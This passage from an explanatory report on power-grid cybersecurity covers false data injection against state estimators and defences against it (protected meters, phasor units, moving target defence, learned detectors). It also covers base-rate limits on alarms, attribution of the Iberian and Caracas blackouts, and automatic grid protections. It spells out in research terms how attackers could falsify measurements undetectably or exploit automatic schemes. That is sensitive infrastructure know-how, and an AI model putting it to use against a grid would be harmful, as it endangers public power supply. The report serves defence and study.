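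Another objection was that the proof used the DC model, while real estimators often use the full AC equations, in which flows depend nonlinearly on voltages and angles. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues tested this in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, using real control-centre software running a simulated network of 27 buses and 40 branches. They gave the attacker only the simplified linear model and tried to falsify the flow on one line with a nominal flow of 260 megawatts. When they changed that reading alone, an error of 20 megawatts went undetected, but the software detected and removed the reading when the error exceeded 30. When they also adjusted six other readings to match, the software raised no bad-data alarm even with an error of 150 megawatts. It then estimated a flow of about 137 megawatts on a line that was really carrying 15 in the opposite direction.

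The false state also affected the rest of the software. Contingency analysis gave 2 warnings before the attack and 27 at 150 megawatts, which could have led an operator to take expensive or harmful action against a nonexistent danger. At 200 megawatts the estimator found no solution, which operators would at least notice. Teixeira and colleagues concluded that utilities should take such attacks seriously, but added that an intruder with so much knowledge and access could probably find an easier way to do harm. The blackouts in Ukraine support that view, since those attackers opened breakers directly.

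According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), nonlinearity helps the operator detect false data unless the attacker knows the estimated state. An attacker who knows it can make a consistent change in the AC model too. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains geometrically why such a change escapes detection. The AC equations allow only certain combinations of readings, and the residual measures how far the received readings are from the nearest allowed combination. The residual therefore can't reveal false readings that form an allowed combination, however the attacker arrived at them.

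Their experiments, published in February, also weaken the objection that attackers cannot obtain H. They trained a neural network on past measurements and the general form of the AC equations, without the particular grid's layout or reactances, and used it to generate false readings. They tested the method on six systems of 14 to 200 buses, with demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility and 2 per cent measurement noise. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the standard test missed more than 95 per cent of the false data, so it flagged false readings no more often than genuine ones. A detector that had learned the normal relations between readings missed even more. The researchers' mathematical guarantee assumes that the network reproduces every measurement exactly, which no trained network does, so the experiments are better evidence. An attacker would still need a long record of the grid's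 measurements and a way to alter new ones. The researchers note that utilities increasingly send such records to outside analytics companies.

### Protecting enough meters

If the utility can guarantee that P12 and P13 are genuine, no undetectable change is possible in the three-bus example. An undetectable change must have the form Hc, which alters P12 by −c₂ and P13 by −c₃. Since neither reading can change, c₂ and c₃ must be zero, so P23 cannot change without detection either. Falsifying P23 alone would break the rule that P12 + P23 equals P13. Protecting only P13 would not be enough, because the consistent false set in the table does not change P13.

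Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that, in the DC model, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. These are a smallest set of measurements from which the whole state can be calculated, with one for each state variable. On the 300-bus system, that is about 300 of the 1,122 meters, or more than a quarter.

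A protected set also helps when operators have to discard readings they know are false. Without it, the estimator may have too few readings left to calculate the state of that area. In the example, if P12 and P23 are both suspect, the estimator cannot calculate the state of bus 2 from P13 alone. If P12 and P13 are protected, the control centre can discard P23 and still know every flow.

The set of protected readings has to match the grid's current configuration. If line 1–3 goes out for maintenance, P13 is zero and no longer helps to find an angle. P23 becomes the only reading that determines the angle at bus 3, and a false value for it would be consistent with all the other readings. The utility must also protect each reading from the instrument onward. A digital signature on an RTU's messages does not help if an intruder controls the RTU, and all of a substation's readings usually pass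 through one RTU.

Few utilities could secure hundreds of meters at once, so researchers have looked for the best order to secure them. Finding the ideal set is a hard computing problem. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposed a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step, and tested it on the IEEE systems. Teixeira and colleagues instead calculated, for each measurement, the smallest number of readings an attacker would have to falsify to change it unnoticed. The number varied widely across their network, and protection is most urgent where it is lowest. Adding every possible meter raised many of these numbers, but it made no vulnerable measurement completely safe, because only trustworthy meters can rule out an attack.

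### Independent synchronised measurements

Phasor measurement units can measure the angles that the estimator would otherwise calculate. In the three-bus example, trustworthy units at buses 1 and 2 would show that θ₂ is −0.1 radians, while the consistent false set implies −0.2. Adding a third unit at bus 3 would give the entire state without using the flow meters. Because a single unit can expose false readings on several lines, utilities can begin with a few well-chosen buses. The 2011 study of strategic protection includes a greedy algorithm for choosing them.

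These units are a useful check only if they are independent of the readings they check. If their data travel through the same RTU or server as the SCADA measurements, one intrusion could falsify both. They also depend on accurate time, usually from satellites. On a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of a third of a millisecond shifts the measured angle by about 0.1 radians, as much as the falsification in the example. Researchers have reproduced this effect with false satellite signals in real-time laboratory tests, according to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written for an IEEE task force (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026). A utility that relies on phasor units for security therefore has to protect their clocks as well as their data.

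### Deliberately changing the grid

A defender can also make the attacker's knowledge of H outdated. Some transmission lines carry small devices, called D-FACTS, that adjust the line's reactance to steer power. In a moving target defence, the control centre uses these devices to change reactances in ways an intruder cannot predict, and updates its own copy of H each time.

Suppose a device raises the reactance of line 1–2 in the example from 1 to 1.5. Genuine readings now satisfy 1.5 × P12 + P23 = P13. If an attacker still uses the old model, adding 0.1 to P12 and taking 0.1 from P23, the two sides differ by 0.05. With meter errors of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.08, so the check would usually miss this change, but it would usually detect one twice as large. Changing the reactance of line 1–2 cannot expose an attacker who adds the same amount to P13 and P23, because the equation still holds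 whatever that reactance is.

The 2024 *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* explains that the defence can expose every attack based on the old model only if the grid has at least twice as many lines, and twice as many meters, as state variables. The three-bus grid has two state variables, so it would need four lines, but it has three. Most real grids also fall short. The defence also raises operating costs, because utilities normally set reactances to make the grid as cheap as possible to run. More frequent changes improve security but disturb operations more. The survey cites an analysis suggesting that a change every few hours is enough to stay ahead of an attacker who learns from measurements.

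The most detailed recent evaluation is Xiao and Weng's *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (October 2026). They used a diffusion model, a type of AI model best known for generating images, to propose several sets of reactances for each grid condition. About a fifth of the lines had devices that could change their reactance by up to half. The attacker knew the full AC model from before the change. The table shows how often the standard bad-data test then detected the attack at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the average extra cost of running the grid, and the computing time for each proposal.

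| How the software chose reactances | 118 buses: detected | Extra cost per hour | Time | 300 buses: detected | Extra cost per hour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimisation | 95.7% | $5,300 | 19.5 s | 94.1% | $18,600 | 96.4 s |
| Optimisation with a neural network estimating cost | 94.4% | $12,900 | 0.8 s | 91.6% | $37,900 | 1.9 s |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 88.3% | $7,600 | 0.1 s | 84.6% | $23,400 | 0.3 s |
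| Diffusion model | 98.5% | $1,700 | 0.6 s | 97.3% | $5,400 | 1.4 s |

The diffusion model detected the most attacks at the lowest cost, but on the smaller grid that cost was still $1,700 an hour, which would come to about $15 million a year. Between 6 and 8 per cent of its proposals produced a grid whose power-flow equations had no solution, so a control centre would have to check each proposal before using it. Each simulated attack shifted the state variables by at least about a tenth of their normal range, and smaller attacks would be harder to detect.

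Xiao and Weng also tested an attacker who keeps learning from measurements taken after the reactances were changed. Detection fell as the attacker collected more data, whichever method chose the reactances. It fell fastest with conventional optimisation, which tends to choose similar settings when conditions are similar. Picking at random among the diffusion model's proposals slowed the decline most, although always using the best-scoring proposal would have looked better against an attacker who did not learn.

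### Learned detectors

Machine learning can help because the residual test examines only one set of readings at a time. A detector trained on the grid's history can also compare the estimated state with the time of day, the weather or readings from a few minutes earlier. If demand in one town suddenly halves on a working morning, the readings may satisfy every equation and still be unlikely. The February experiments by Xiao and Weng do not rule out this approach, because the learned detector that failed in them checked only whether readings were consistent with each other.

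Many recent detectors use graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring buses along the lines of the grid. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes one that outperformed earlier detectors on test systems of 14, 118 and 300 buses, and others that can locate the false readings. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) builds in the rule from the three-bus example, that the angle differences around any closed loop must cancel out. On systems of 14 to 118 buses, this separated genuine readings from false ones better than learning from data alone. The attacker in that study had learned the grid's behaviour from data and imitated it imperfectly. A change of exactly the form Hc satisfies the rule around every loop, so this check would not detect it.

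Good results on a test system may not carry over to a working grid. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) warns that deep-learning detectors can perform poorly when the grid's operating conditions change or when the training data did not include that type of attack. Attackers can also adapt to a learned detector, and *Graph Machine Learning* lists tests against such attackers as an open challenge. Zografopoulos and colleagues add that detectors tested only on idealised grid models often fail when exposed to real noise, communication delays and protection relays. Detectors tested with actual grid equipment connected to a simulator transfer to practice far more reliably.

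## Detecting intrusions and telling an attack from a fault

The attackers in Ukraine could open breakers with ordinary commands, so they did not need to falsify measurements. To catch such an attack, software has to check commands, logins and network traffic as well as measurements. Signature detection looks for traces of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Anomaly detection looks for behaviour that departs from a learned or calculated baseline. A physics-based check calculates what a command would do to the grid and raises an alarm if the result would be dangerous.

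### One breaker command, three detectors

Suppose that at 02:25 an RTU receives a correctly formed command from an operator's workstation to open a breaker. Opening it would disconnect one of the two remaining lines between Seattle and Renton in the earlier example, each loaded to about 70 per cent of its limit.

A signature detector misses an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and sends a command over a standard protocol. It would have raised an alarm if the intruder had run a known program such as Industroyer on the workstation. Signatures cause few false alarms and identify the attack, but they work only on attacks that someone has seen before.

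An anomaly detector has a record of the past year's traffic, in which this workstation opened a few breakers a week, nearly always during the day and after an engineer had filed a work order. A command at 02:25 with no work order is rare, so the detector flags it. It would also flag a new attack that matches no signature, or an operator disconnecting a damaged line during a storm.

The physics-based check runs the command through a model of the grid, finds that the remaining line would carry about 135 per cent of its limit, and raises an alarm regardless of who sent the command. Research cited in *AdaptoNet* (2026) calls this runtime semantic security analysis, because it examines what a command would mean for the grid. The calculation can be fast. In *RESILAGENT*, Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues (2026) solved a 14-bus test grid in about 16 milliseconds on a laptop, though a real grid has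 thousands of buses. To block a command, the check must sit between the control centre and the breaker, which adds another device that can fail.

The three detectors disagree about similar commands in other circumstances:

| Command | Signature | Anomaly | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the Seattle–Renton line at 02:25, using a stolen password | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The same command at 10:15, during planned work | No alarm | Probably none | Alarm |
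| Open a lightly loaded line at 02:25, using a stolen password | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Open a lightly loaded line at 10:15, using a known malicious program | Alarm | Probably none | No alarm |

The physics-based check can miss an attacker who opens several breakers in turn if each step looks safe on its own. It also depends on genuine measurements, since false ones could make a dangerous command look harmless. A simpler version checks whether fixed rules, called physical invariants, hold, such as the rule that the power entering a substation must match the power leaving it. *LLM-assisted Physical Invariant Extraction for Cyber-Physical Systems Anomaly Detection* (Abshari, Fu and Sridhar, 2024) notes that experts usually have to write these rules by hand for each system, which is expensive, and proposes using a language model to help extract them.

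### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a detector examines a million events a day, 10 of which are malicious. It detects 99 per cent of the malicious events, and its false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, so it wrongly flags one harmless event in every thousand. Each day it produces

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms, and
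999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about 1 per cent of the alarms are real. If an analyst needs five minutes to examine each, one day's alarms take 84 hours of work. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the share of events that are malicious. Statisticians call b the base rate.

Improving detection from 99 to 100 per cent would add one real alarm every ten days and would not reduce the number of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 9.9 false alarms a day, a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. For nine in ten to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 900,000.

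One way to get there is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If both have the rates above and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both flag about one in a million harmless events, so the utility would get one false alarm a day and still catch 9.8 of the 10 malicious events. However, their mistakes are often related, because an unannounced maintenance job can cause both an odd login and an odd breaker movement. Two detectors are less likely to make related mistakes if they use different evidence, such as network traffic and power flows.

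Kekatos and colleagues combined grid measurements with a cyber signal to detect attacks on the 14-bus grid. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal sample, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grid measurements alone scored 0.81, the cyber signal alone 0.68, and the two together 0.84. The cyber signal was synthetic, and the researchers chose how far an attack would shift it, so the size of the gain partly reflects their choice. They describe the test as a proxy and do not claim that it validates the design for a real operator.

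### What learned detectors have achieved

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has installed a learned detector at a utility's site. It is meant to recognise physical problems, cyberattacks and both at once. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. A poor reconstruction probably means the data contain something the network has not seen before. Sandia's *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes how the team put the software on small single-board computers and connected them at a test site of the Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM). According to R&D World, the detector had already passed trials on emulated networks and with real equipment connected to a simulator.

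The autoencoder could not show operators where a problem was. Sandia's newer project, Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2), uses a language model to help operators locate problems. According to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026), the team first built a conventional detector. Because some attacks kept the readings within their normal ranges, the lead researcher, Georgios Fragkos, spent two months preparing the data so that the system could detect them. It reached 85 per cent accuracy.

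C2E2 automates that preparation. Software writes a text description of each part of the grid, including its connections, measurements and network activity. A language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing how the items in the description relate to each other. Ordinary machine-learning classifiers, which need little computing power, then use the embeddings to detect whether there is an attack and where on the grid it is. Training now takes a couple of hours, and Sandia puts the accuracy at 95 per cent.

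The published test was narrow. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches* describes a simulated neighbourhood network of 123 buses with 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles. The researchers staged only one kind of attack, on the controls that solar inverters use to counteract high voltage. The 95 per cent figure also does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. In the base-rate example, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.999 per cent accurate, and a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless events would raise 50,000 false alarms a day.

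The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026), published in September, says C2E2 already enables utility operators to detect threats in near real time. Five weeks earlier, Fragkos had said he still wanted to run a trial with a utility. His team first has to deal with hallucinations, in which the language model invents or misreads data while preparing them for the classifier. The classifier can then report a nonexistent threat or miss a real one. A successor project called GANDALF will try to measure how often this happens, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*.

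Other researchers have used language models to tell attacks from faults at a single device. A transformer's differential relay compares the current going in with the current coming out, and disconnects the transformer if they do not match. An attacker can therefore disconnect a healthy transformer by falsifying one of the measurements. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) describes a model trained on examples of both attacks and real faults, with the relay's measurements written out as text. It detected 97.6 per cent of the attacks, still let the relay respond to real faults, and took less than 6 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

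Detection speed varies greatly with the design. *Zero-Shot Power System Anomaly Detection and Mitigation Using Large Language Models* (Sadeghi Gougheri and Sun, 2026) uses a language model without training it on labelled examples. The model predicts the next readings, and a large difference between the predicted and actual readings counts as an anomaly. On a 13-bus test network it caught every event, but the average delay was 170 seconds. That may be soon enough for equipment slowly drifting out of range, but an attacker with a script could open every breaker in a district in that time.

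A language model may be unnecessary where engineers can supply the physics directly. Kekatos and colleagues compared a small neural network given only raw voltages with a much simpler statistical method given how far each voltage was from its expected value. When the false changes were about twice the size of normal measurement noise, the simple method scored 0.82 on the scale described above and the neural network scored 0.61. The neural network did as well only when the changes were at least four times the noise. The researchers think a person would probably notice changes that large anyway.

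### Why laboratory scores may not carry over

Test datasets usually contain far more attacks than a working grid does. In *Intelligent Detection and Early Warning of Power System Cybersecurity Threats*, Li, Lin and Li describe a detector from the State Grid Corporation of China that combines SCADA logs, phasor measurements, network traffic and a map of the grid. They report that it caught 96.3 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of harmless samples, and that 94.2 per cent of its alarms were real. By the formula above, those three figures are consistent only if about 31 per cent of the test samples were attacks. On a grid with a million events a day, 10 of them attacks, the same detector would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, and roughly one alarm in 2,800 would be real.

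Small tests also cannot establish the very low false alarm rates that a utility needs. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless events, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The 14-bus comparison of detectors used 800 snapshots of the grid. Even if all of them had been harmless and none had set off an alarm, the rate could have been nearly 0.4 per cent. To show a rate below one in 100,000, a detector would have to process about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm. A busy utility produces that many in a morning, but a quiet morning would not test the detector during storms or emergency repairs, or when a new solar farm is connected.

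Utilities have very few confirmed attacks to learn from, so researchers train detectors on simulated ones, and a detector may learn to recognise features of the simulation rather than of an attack. If one simulated attack yields thousands of almost identical samples and the researchers split them at random, the test data will include near-copies of the training data. A fairer test holds back whole attacks, or a whole type of attack, from training.

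Adrian Chavez of Sandia's autoencoder team said in the IoT M2M Council's *Sandia researchers use AI to detect cyber attacks on grid* that nothing compares with seeing realistic traffic at an actual site. A field trial like the one at PNM can show how often a detector flags harmless events. It shows much less about how well the detector catches attacks unless someone stages them there, which a utility can seldom allow on equipment that is supplying customers.

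### Attacks on the detector itself

Attackers can also target a learned detector. In evasion, an attacker adjusts malicious activity until the detector scores it as normal, for instance by keeping each change small. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which the detector learns, so that it treats the attack as normal. An intruder can also unintentionally poison a detector that regularly retrains on recent traffic. A detector trained at the large Polish heat and power plant during the months when an intruder was in its network could have learned to treat the intruder's logins as normal.

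In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested defences against evasion in models that forecast electricity demand. Small changes to the meter readings can lead a utility to buy the wrong amount of power or cut off customers unnecessarily. The attacker in their tests could query the forecasting model and knew how the defence worked in general, but not its exact settings.

Their defence uses six small learned programs that each examine a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the consistency of the forecast. A seventh weighs their results and accepts or rejects the readings. If it rejects them, another program finds a similar genuine period in the same customer's history and uses it to filter out the suspicious changes, so the forecast can continue. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real,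 was above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack. Repair reduced the distortion in the readings by up to 83 per cent. Detection and repair together took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16-millisecond limit that the researchers took from an industry standard.

F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so the base-rate problem applies here too. The defence adds readings it accepts to a trusted record used to judge later ones. An attacker who repeatedly got small changes accepted might therefore shift what the defence treats as normal. Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not reach the clean training data, so their results do not cover poisoning. Utilities can reduce that risk by keeping an old, protected dataset and checking that each retrained detector still catches the attacks in it.

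One older remedy, training a detector on disguised attacks, takes a lot of computation for large models and can prepare the detector only for disguises it has seen. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input and averages the results. Its mathematical guarantee covers only certain kinds of change to the input, which may not include attacks that unfold over time. Combining a learned detector with a physics-based check makes the attacker's job harder than either would alone, because the command has to look both routine and safe for the grid.

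### From an alarm to a cause and a culprit

Detection means establishing that something is abnormal. Diagnosis means finding the cause, which may be a fault, a mistake or an attack. Attribution means identifying who was responsible for an attack. The staff of the smaller Polish heating plant detected that the turbine had stopped but misdiagnosed the cause, and investigators still disagree about attribution.

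A grid measurement can often help detect a problem but rarely shows whether the cause is a fault or an attack, because a breaker opens in the same way for both. Other records can quickly change the estimated probability of an attack. In an invented example, one in a thousand unexplained breaker openings is malicious, and an unfamiliar login comes shortly before 90 per cent of the malicious openings and 0.5 per cent of the innocent ones. Finding such a login raises the probability of an attack from 0.1 to about 15 per cent. If the login also has no matching work order, which is true of 95 per cent of malicious logins and 10 per cent of innocent ones, the probability rises to about 63 per cent. Quick checks of login records and work orders can therefore be more useful than a better sensor on the breaker.

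Proof of an intrusion does not prove that the intruder caused the outage. For example, American investigators reached no conclusion about the role of BlackEnergy malware infections in Ukraine's 2015 blackout. The absence of malware is weaker evidence against an intrusion than its presence is for one, because intruders can use stolen passwords and wipe the logs.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

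On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Detection was immediate. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and disconnected more than 31,000 megawatts of demand. Many people suspected a cyberattack. That afternoon, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said he was not ruling out any hypothesis, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, provisionally ruled out a cyberattack early on.

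The government took longer. In mid-May the responsible minister, Sara Aagesen, told parliament there was no sign of an attack on the system operator, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Spain says no cyberattack on grid operator during blackout*. Her statement did not rule out an attack on a power station or on a company that controls many small ones. A government committee investigated more widely and approved its findings on 16 June, as the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* records. The committee's cybersecurity group found no unauthorised access, no malware and no sign of an intruder moving between computers, according to the Spanish government's *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*. The group also found security weaknesses unrelated to the blackout. It gave generating plants lower priority than control centres and examined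 the plants through documents and data.

Finding the cause of a blackout is much stronger evidence against an attack than failing to find malware. After the blackout of 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts with leaders from two unaffected countries. Its final report, summarised by ENTSO-E (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generators disconnecting in Spain. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. If they had been helping to hold it down, it rises further and more of them disconnect. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls this the first blackout of its kind in Europe, so a detector trained on past faults would have had no example of it. An anomaly detector would surely have raised an alarm, but the alarm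 might not have shown whether the cause was a fault or an attack, because an unprecedented case of either can be unlike anything in the training data.

The panel needed almost 11 months to complete the diagnosis. By October 2025, it had established the sequence of events but had not yet explained some losses of generation. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, told reporters that month that nothing in the panel's findings pointed to a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025).

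### The Caracas blackout of January 2026

US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, before dawn on 3 January 2026, and parts of Caracas lost power during the raid. It is clearer who caused the outage than how they did it. President Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights, and many news reports described a cyberattack.

The physical damage is well documented. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, published the exact locations of two damaged substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar. The state electricity company, Corpoelec, said the attack put four 69-kilovolt lines out of service. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos of damage at a third substation. Grid and military specialists who saw the footage told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages.

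American officials have confirmed a cyber role in the raid but not in the blackout. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that US Cyber Command had contributed "cyber effects and intelligence", but did not mention the grid. In September the CIA's deputy director credited cyber operations with the intelligence that helped find Maduro, according to Matishak (2026) in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*.

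The claim that hackers cut the power comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to the *New York Times*, according to La Tercera's *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela*. They said most residents lost power for only minutes, but districts near the military base where Maduro was captured were without it for up to 36 hours. *Hacking the Grid* (Zonouz, 2026) states as fact that manipulated control systems, not bombed equipment, caused the blackout, but this is hard to reconcile with the damaged substations. The extent of the outage is also disputed. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that her colleagues in the country had seen no widespread blackout and that the affected areas were without power for a couple of hours.

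Both explanations could be partly right. A cyber operation might have interrupted supply briefly over a wide area while bullets and explosives caused the long outages near the base. Time-stamped records from breakers and RTUs could show whether commands opened any breakers before the strikes, but the public accounts cite no such records. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* points out that Venezuela's neglected grid makes the cause even harder to establish. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack for a huge blackout in 2019, but most experts attributed it to decay and a fire near the main transmission lines.

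### What to do before the cause is known

Operators cannot wait months for a diagnosis. Shamina Hossain-McKenzie, who led Sandia's autoencoder project, said in T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues* (2025) that the most important thing in any disturbance is to keep the grid working reliably. Much of that work is the same whatever the cause, because an overloaded line needs relief whether lightning or an intruder disconnected its neighbour. The cause matters more for some of the other things an operator might do:

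| Action | If a fault opened the breaker | If an intruder opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the load on the surviving line | Prevents a second loss | Prevents a second loss |
| Phone the substation or a neighbouring control room | Confirms the damage | May reveal that the screen is wrong |
| Close the breaker remotely at once | May put current back into damaged equipment | The intruder may open it again, or may have disabled the relays |
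| Reset a device that has stopped responding | May repair it | May erase evidence and leave the intruder's access in place |

The first two actions make sense whether the cause is an attack or a fault, so an operator can take them immediately. The other two can wait for a quick check unless customers' safety depends on them. If a reset is urgent, copying the device's logs first may take only minutes and can save investigators months.

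The operator should also call the security team before anyone has confirmed an attack, and give the time and the equipment involved so that the team can search its own records. PNM's staff told the Sandia researchers that grid operators and cyber defenders needed a fast, automatic connection. A call about what turns out to be a broken relay wastes a few minutes, as long as operators do not call about every alarm.

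A 90-second cascade leaves no time for any of these steps, so the outcome depends on protection settings and automatic controls that engineers chose beforehand. The uncertainty continues into the restoration, when operators must decide whether they trust their screens and relays enough to re-energise the grid. Portugal had power back after 12 hours and Spain after 16. More than two weeks later, Aagesen told parliament that nobody appeared to have attacked the grid operator.

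## Degrees of automation, from advice to independent action

During the 90-second Iberian cascade, relays and other automatic devices disconnected generators and customers before operators could intervene, and none of them needed AI. An automatic device acts without a person whenever a preset condition occurs. An autonomous system also chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, so its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do. "AI-driven" describes how a system produces its outputs, regardless of its power to act on them. A language model that summarises alarms is far more sophisticated than a protection relay, but it cannot open a breaker unless someone has connected it to the controls.

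Official definitions can blur these differences. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from seven countries, counts even ladder logic as AI. Ladder logic is the simple if-then programming that runs on industrial controllers, so by this definition grids have used AI for decades. But the guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, which are harder to make safe and secure.

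### The automatic defences grids already have

| Defence | Typical time | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Under 0.1 seconds to a few seconds | Current or voltage beyond a limit at one place | Opens the nearest breakers |
| Under-frequency load shedding | A few tenths of a second after the trigger | Frequency below a set level | Disconnects blocks of customers |
| Remedial action scheme | About 0.1 seconds to several seconds | A particular combination of events, such as the loss of two generators | Disconnects chosen generators or customers, or reconfigures lines |
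| Automatic generation control | New signals every few seconds, with effects over minutes | Imbalance between supply and demand in one area | Raises or lowers the output of power stations |

Many relays wait less time the larger the current is. One standard curve sets the delay in seconds at

t = k × 0.14 / ((I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1),

where I is the measured current, Iₛ is the current at which the relay starts timing, and k is a multiplier. Engineers choose k so that the relay closest to a fault acts first. With k at 0.1 and Iₛ at 600 amps, a current of 1,200 amps opens the breaker after about 1 second, and 6,000 amps opens it after 0.3 seconds. Anyone who knows the settings can work out beforehand what the relay will do.

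Under-frequency load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. Suppose the 50-hertz grid in the earlier example, with H at 5 seconds, loses 20 per cent of its generation. The frequency falls by 1 hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz after one second. If relays then disconnect 5 per cent of demand at each of 49.0, 48.8, 48.6 and 48.4 hertz, the fall slows at every step and stops about 2.5 seconds after the loss. This calculation ignores the relays' delays and any help from power stations. Each relay measures the frequency for itself, so load shedding works even if every link to the control centre has failed. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to work out which parts of the grid could separate into islands and to design the programme around them.

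A remedial action scheme deals with a problem that engineers have found in advance by simulation. NERC (2014) proposed defining it as a scheme that detects predetermined conditions and automatically takes corrective action. *Wide Area Special Protection* describes one in the western United States, where the owner of a generating unit wanted to raise its output by 120 megawatts. Studies showed that losing two units at the higher output could overload the lines between California and Oregon and pull the frequency slightly below 59.75 hertz. To prevent this, the scheme disconnects 120 megawatts of demand if both units fail.

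Automatic generation control (AGC) runs in the control centre. It calculates an area control error, which NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) explains as a combination of two differences. Leaving out small corrections,

error = (actual export − scheduled export) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency),

where β is the number of megawatts the area must contribute for each hertz of deviation. Suppose an area should be exporting 100 megawatts but is exporting 60, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and β is 500. The error is −40 − 10, or −50 megawatts, so AGC tells power stations in the area to produce about 50 megawatts more. NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* treats collecting the data less often than every six seconds as a violation.

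### Why engineers accept them, and how they go wrong

Each of these defences has a narrow purpose and fixed logic, so engineers can test it against the events it is meant to handle. The 2015 draft of NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* requires extensive checks even for such simple programs. The regional reliability coordinator must review and approve a scheme before it enters service. Planners must re-evaluate it at least every 60 months, because the grid around it changes, and its owner must test it at least every six years. The owner must also analyse, within 120 days, each time the scheme operated or failed to operate when it should have. FERC, the US energy regulator, describes the same advance review and five-yearly evaluation in its account of the standard.

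The draft also limits the harm a mistake may do. If one component fails and sets off the scheme unnecessarily, the grid must remain stable, with no cascading failures and no equipment operating beyond its rating. An engineer can check this by simulating the scheme's few possible actions. There is no comparable list of actions to simulate for an AI agent that can combine many tools in any order it chooses.

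Fixed logic can still act wrongly when conditions differ from those its designers expected. The relay that disconnected the Sammis–Star line in 2003 responded to high current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. The US-Canada investigators found that the line was heavily overloaded but had no fault. The relay worked as its settings required, and the disconnection started the cascade.

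Load shedding faces a gradual change in grid conditions. Solar farms and batteries connect through electronics and normally add no spinning mass, so the inertia constant H falls as they replace large generators. With H at 2 seconds instead of 5, the same 20 per cent loss makes the frequency fall by 2.5 hertz per second. If a relay takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the frequency falls a further 0.5 hertz before it acts, compared with 0.2 hertz before. In *A Novel Underfrequency Load-Shedding Solution to Avoid Blackouts*, Jones, Sibhat and colleagues (2025) propose a design for these conditions. Preset load-shedding steps may also disconnect a district whose rooftop panels are producing more than it uses, which makes the shortage worse.

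Attackers can exploit automatic defences too. A false signal that both generating units had failed could make the western scheme disconnect 120 megawatts of customer load, without the intruder commanding any customer's breaker. NERC's draft considers unnecessary operation caused by a single faulty component, but an intruder might falsify several signals at once. AGC usually takes its readings straight from SCADA, before state estimation has checked them. If an attacker made the 60-megawatt export in the example look like 160, the error would change from −50 to +50 megawatts, and AGC would reduce generation in an area already short of it.

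### A scale of automation
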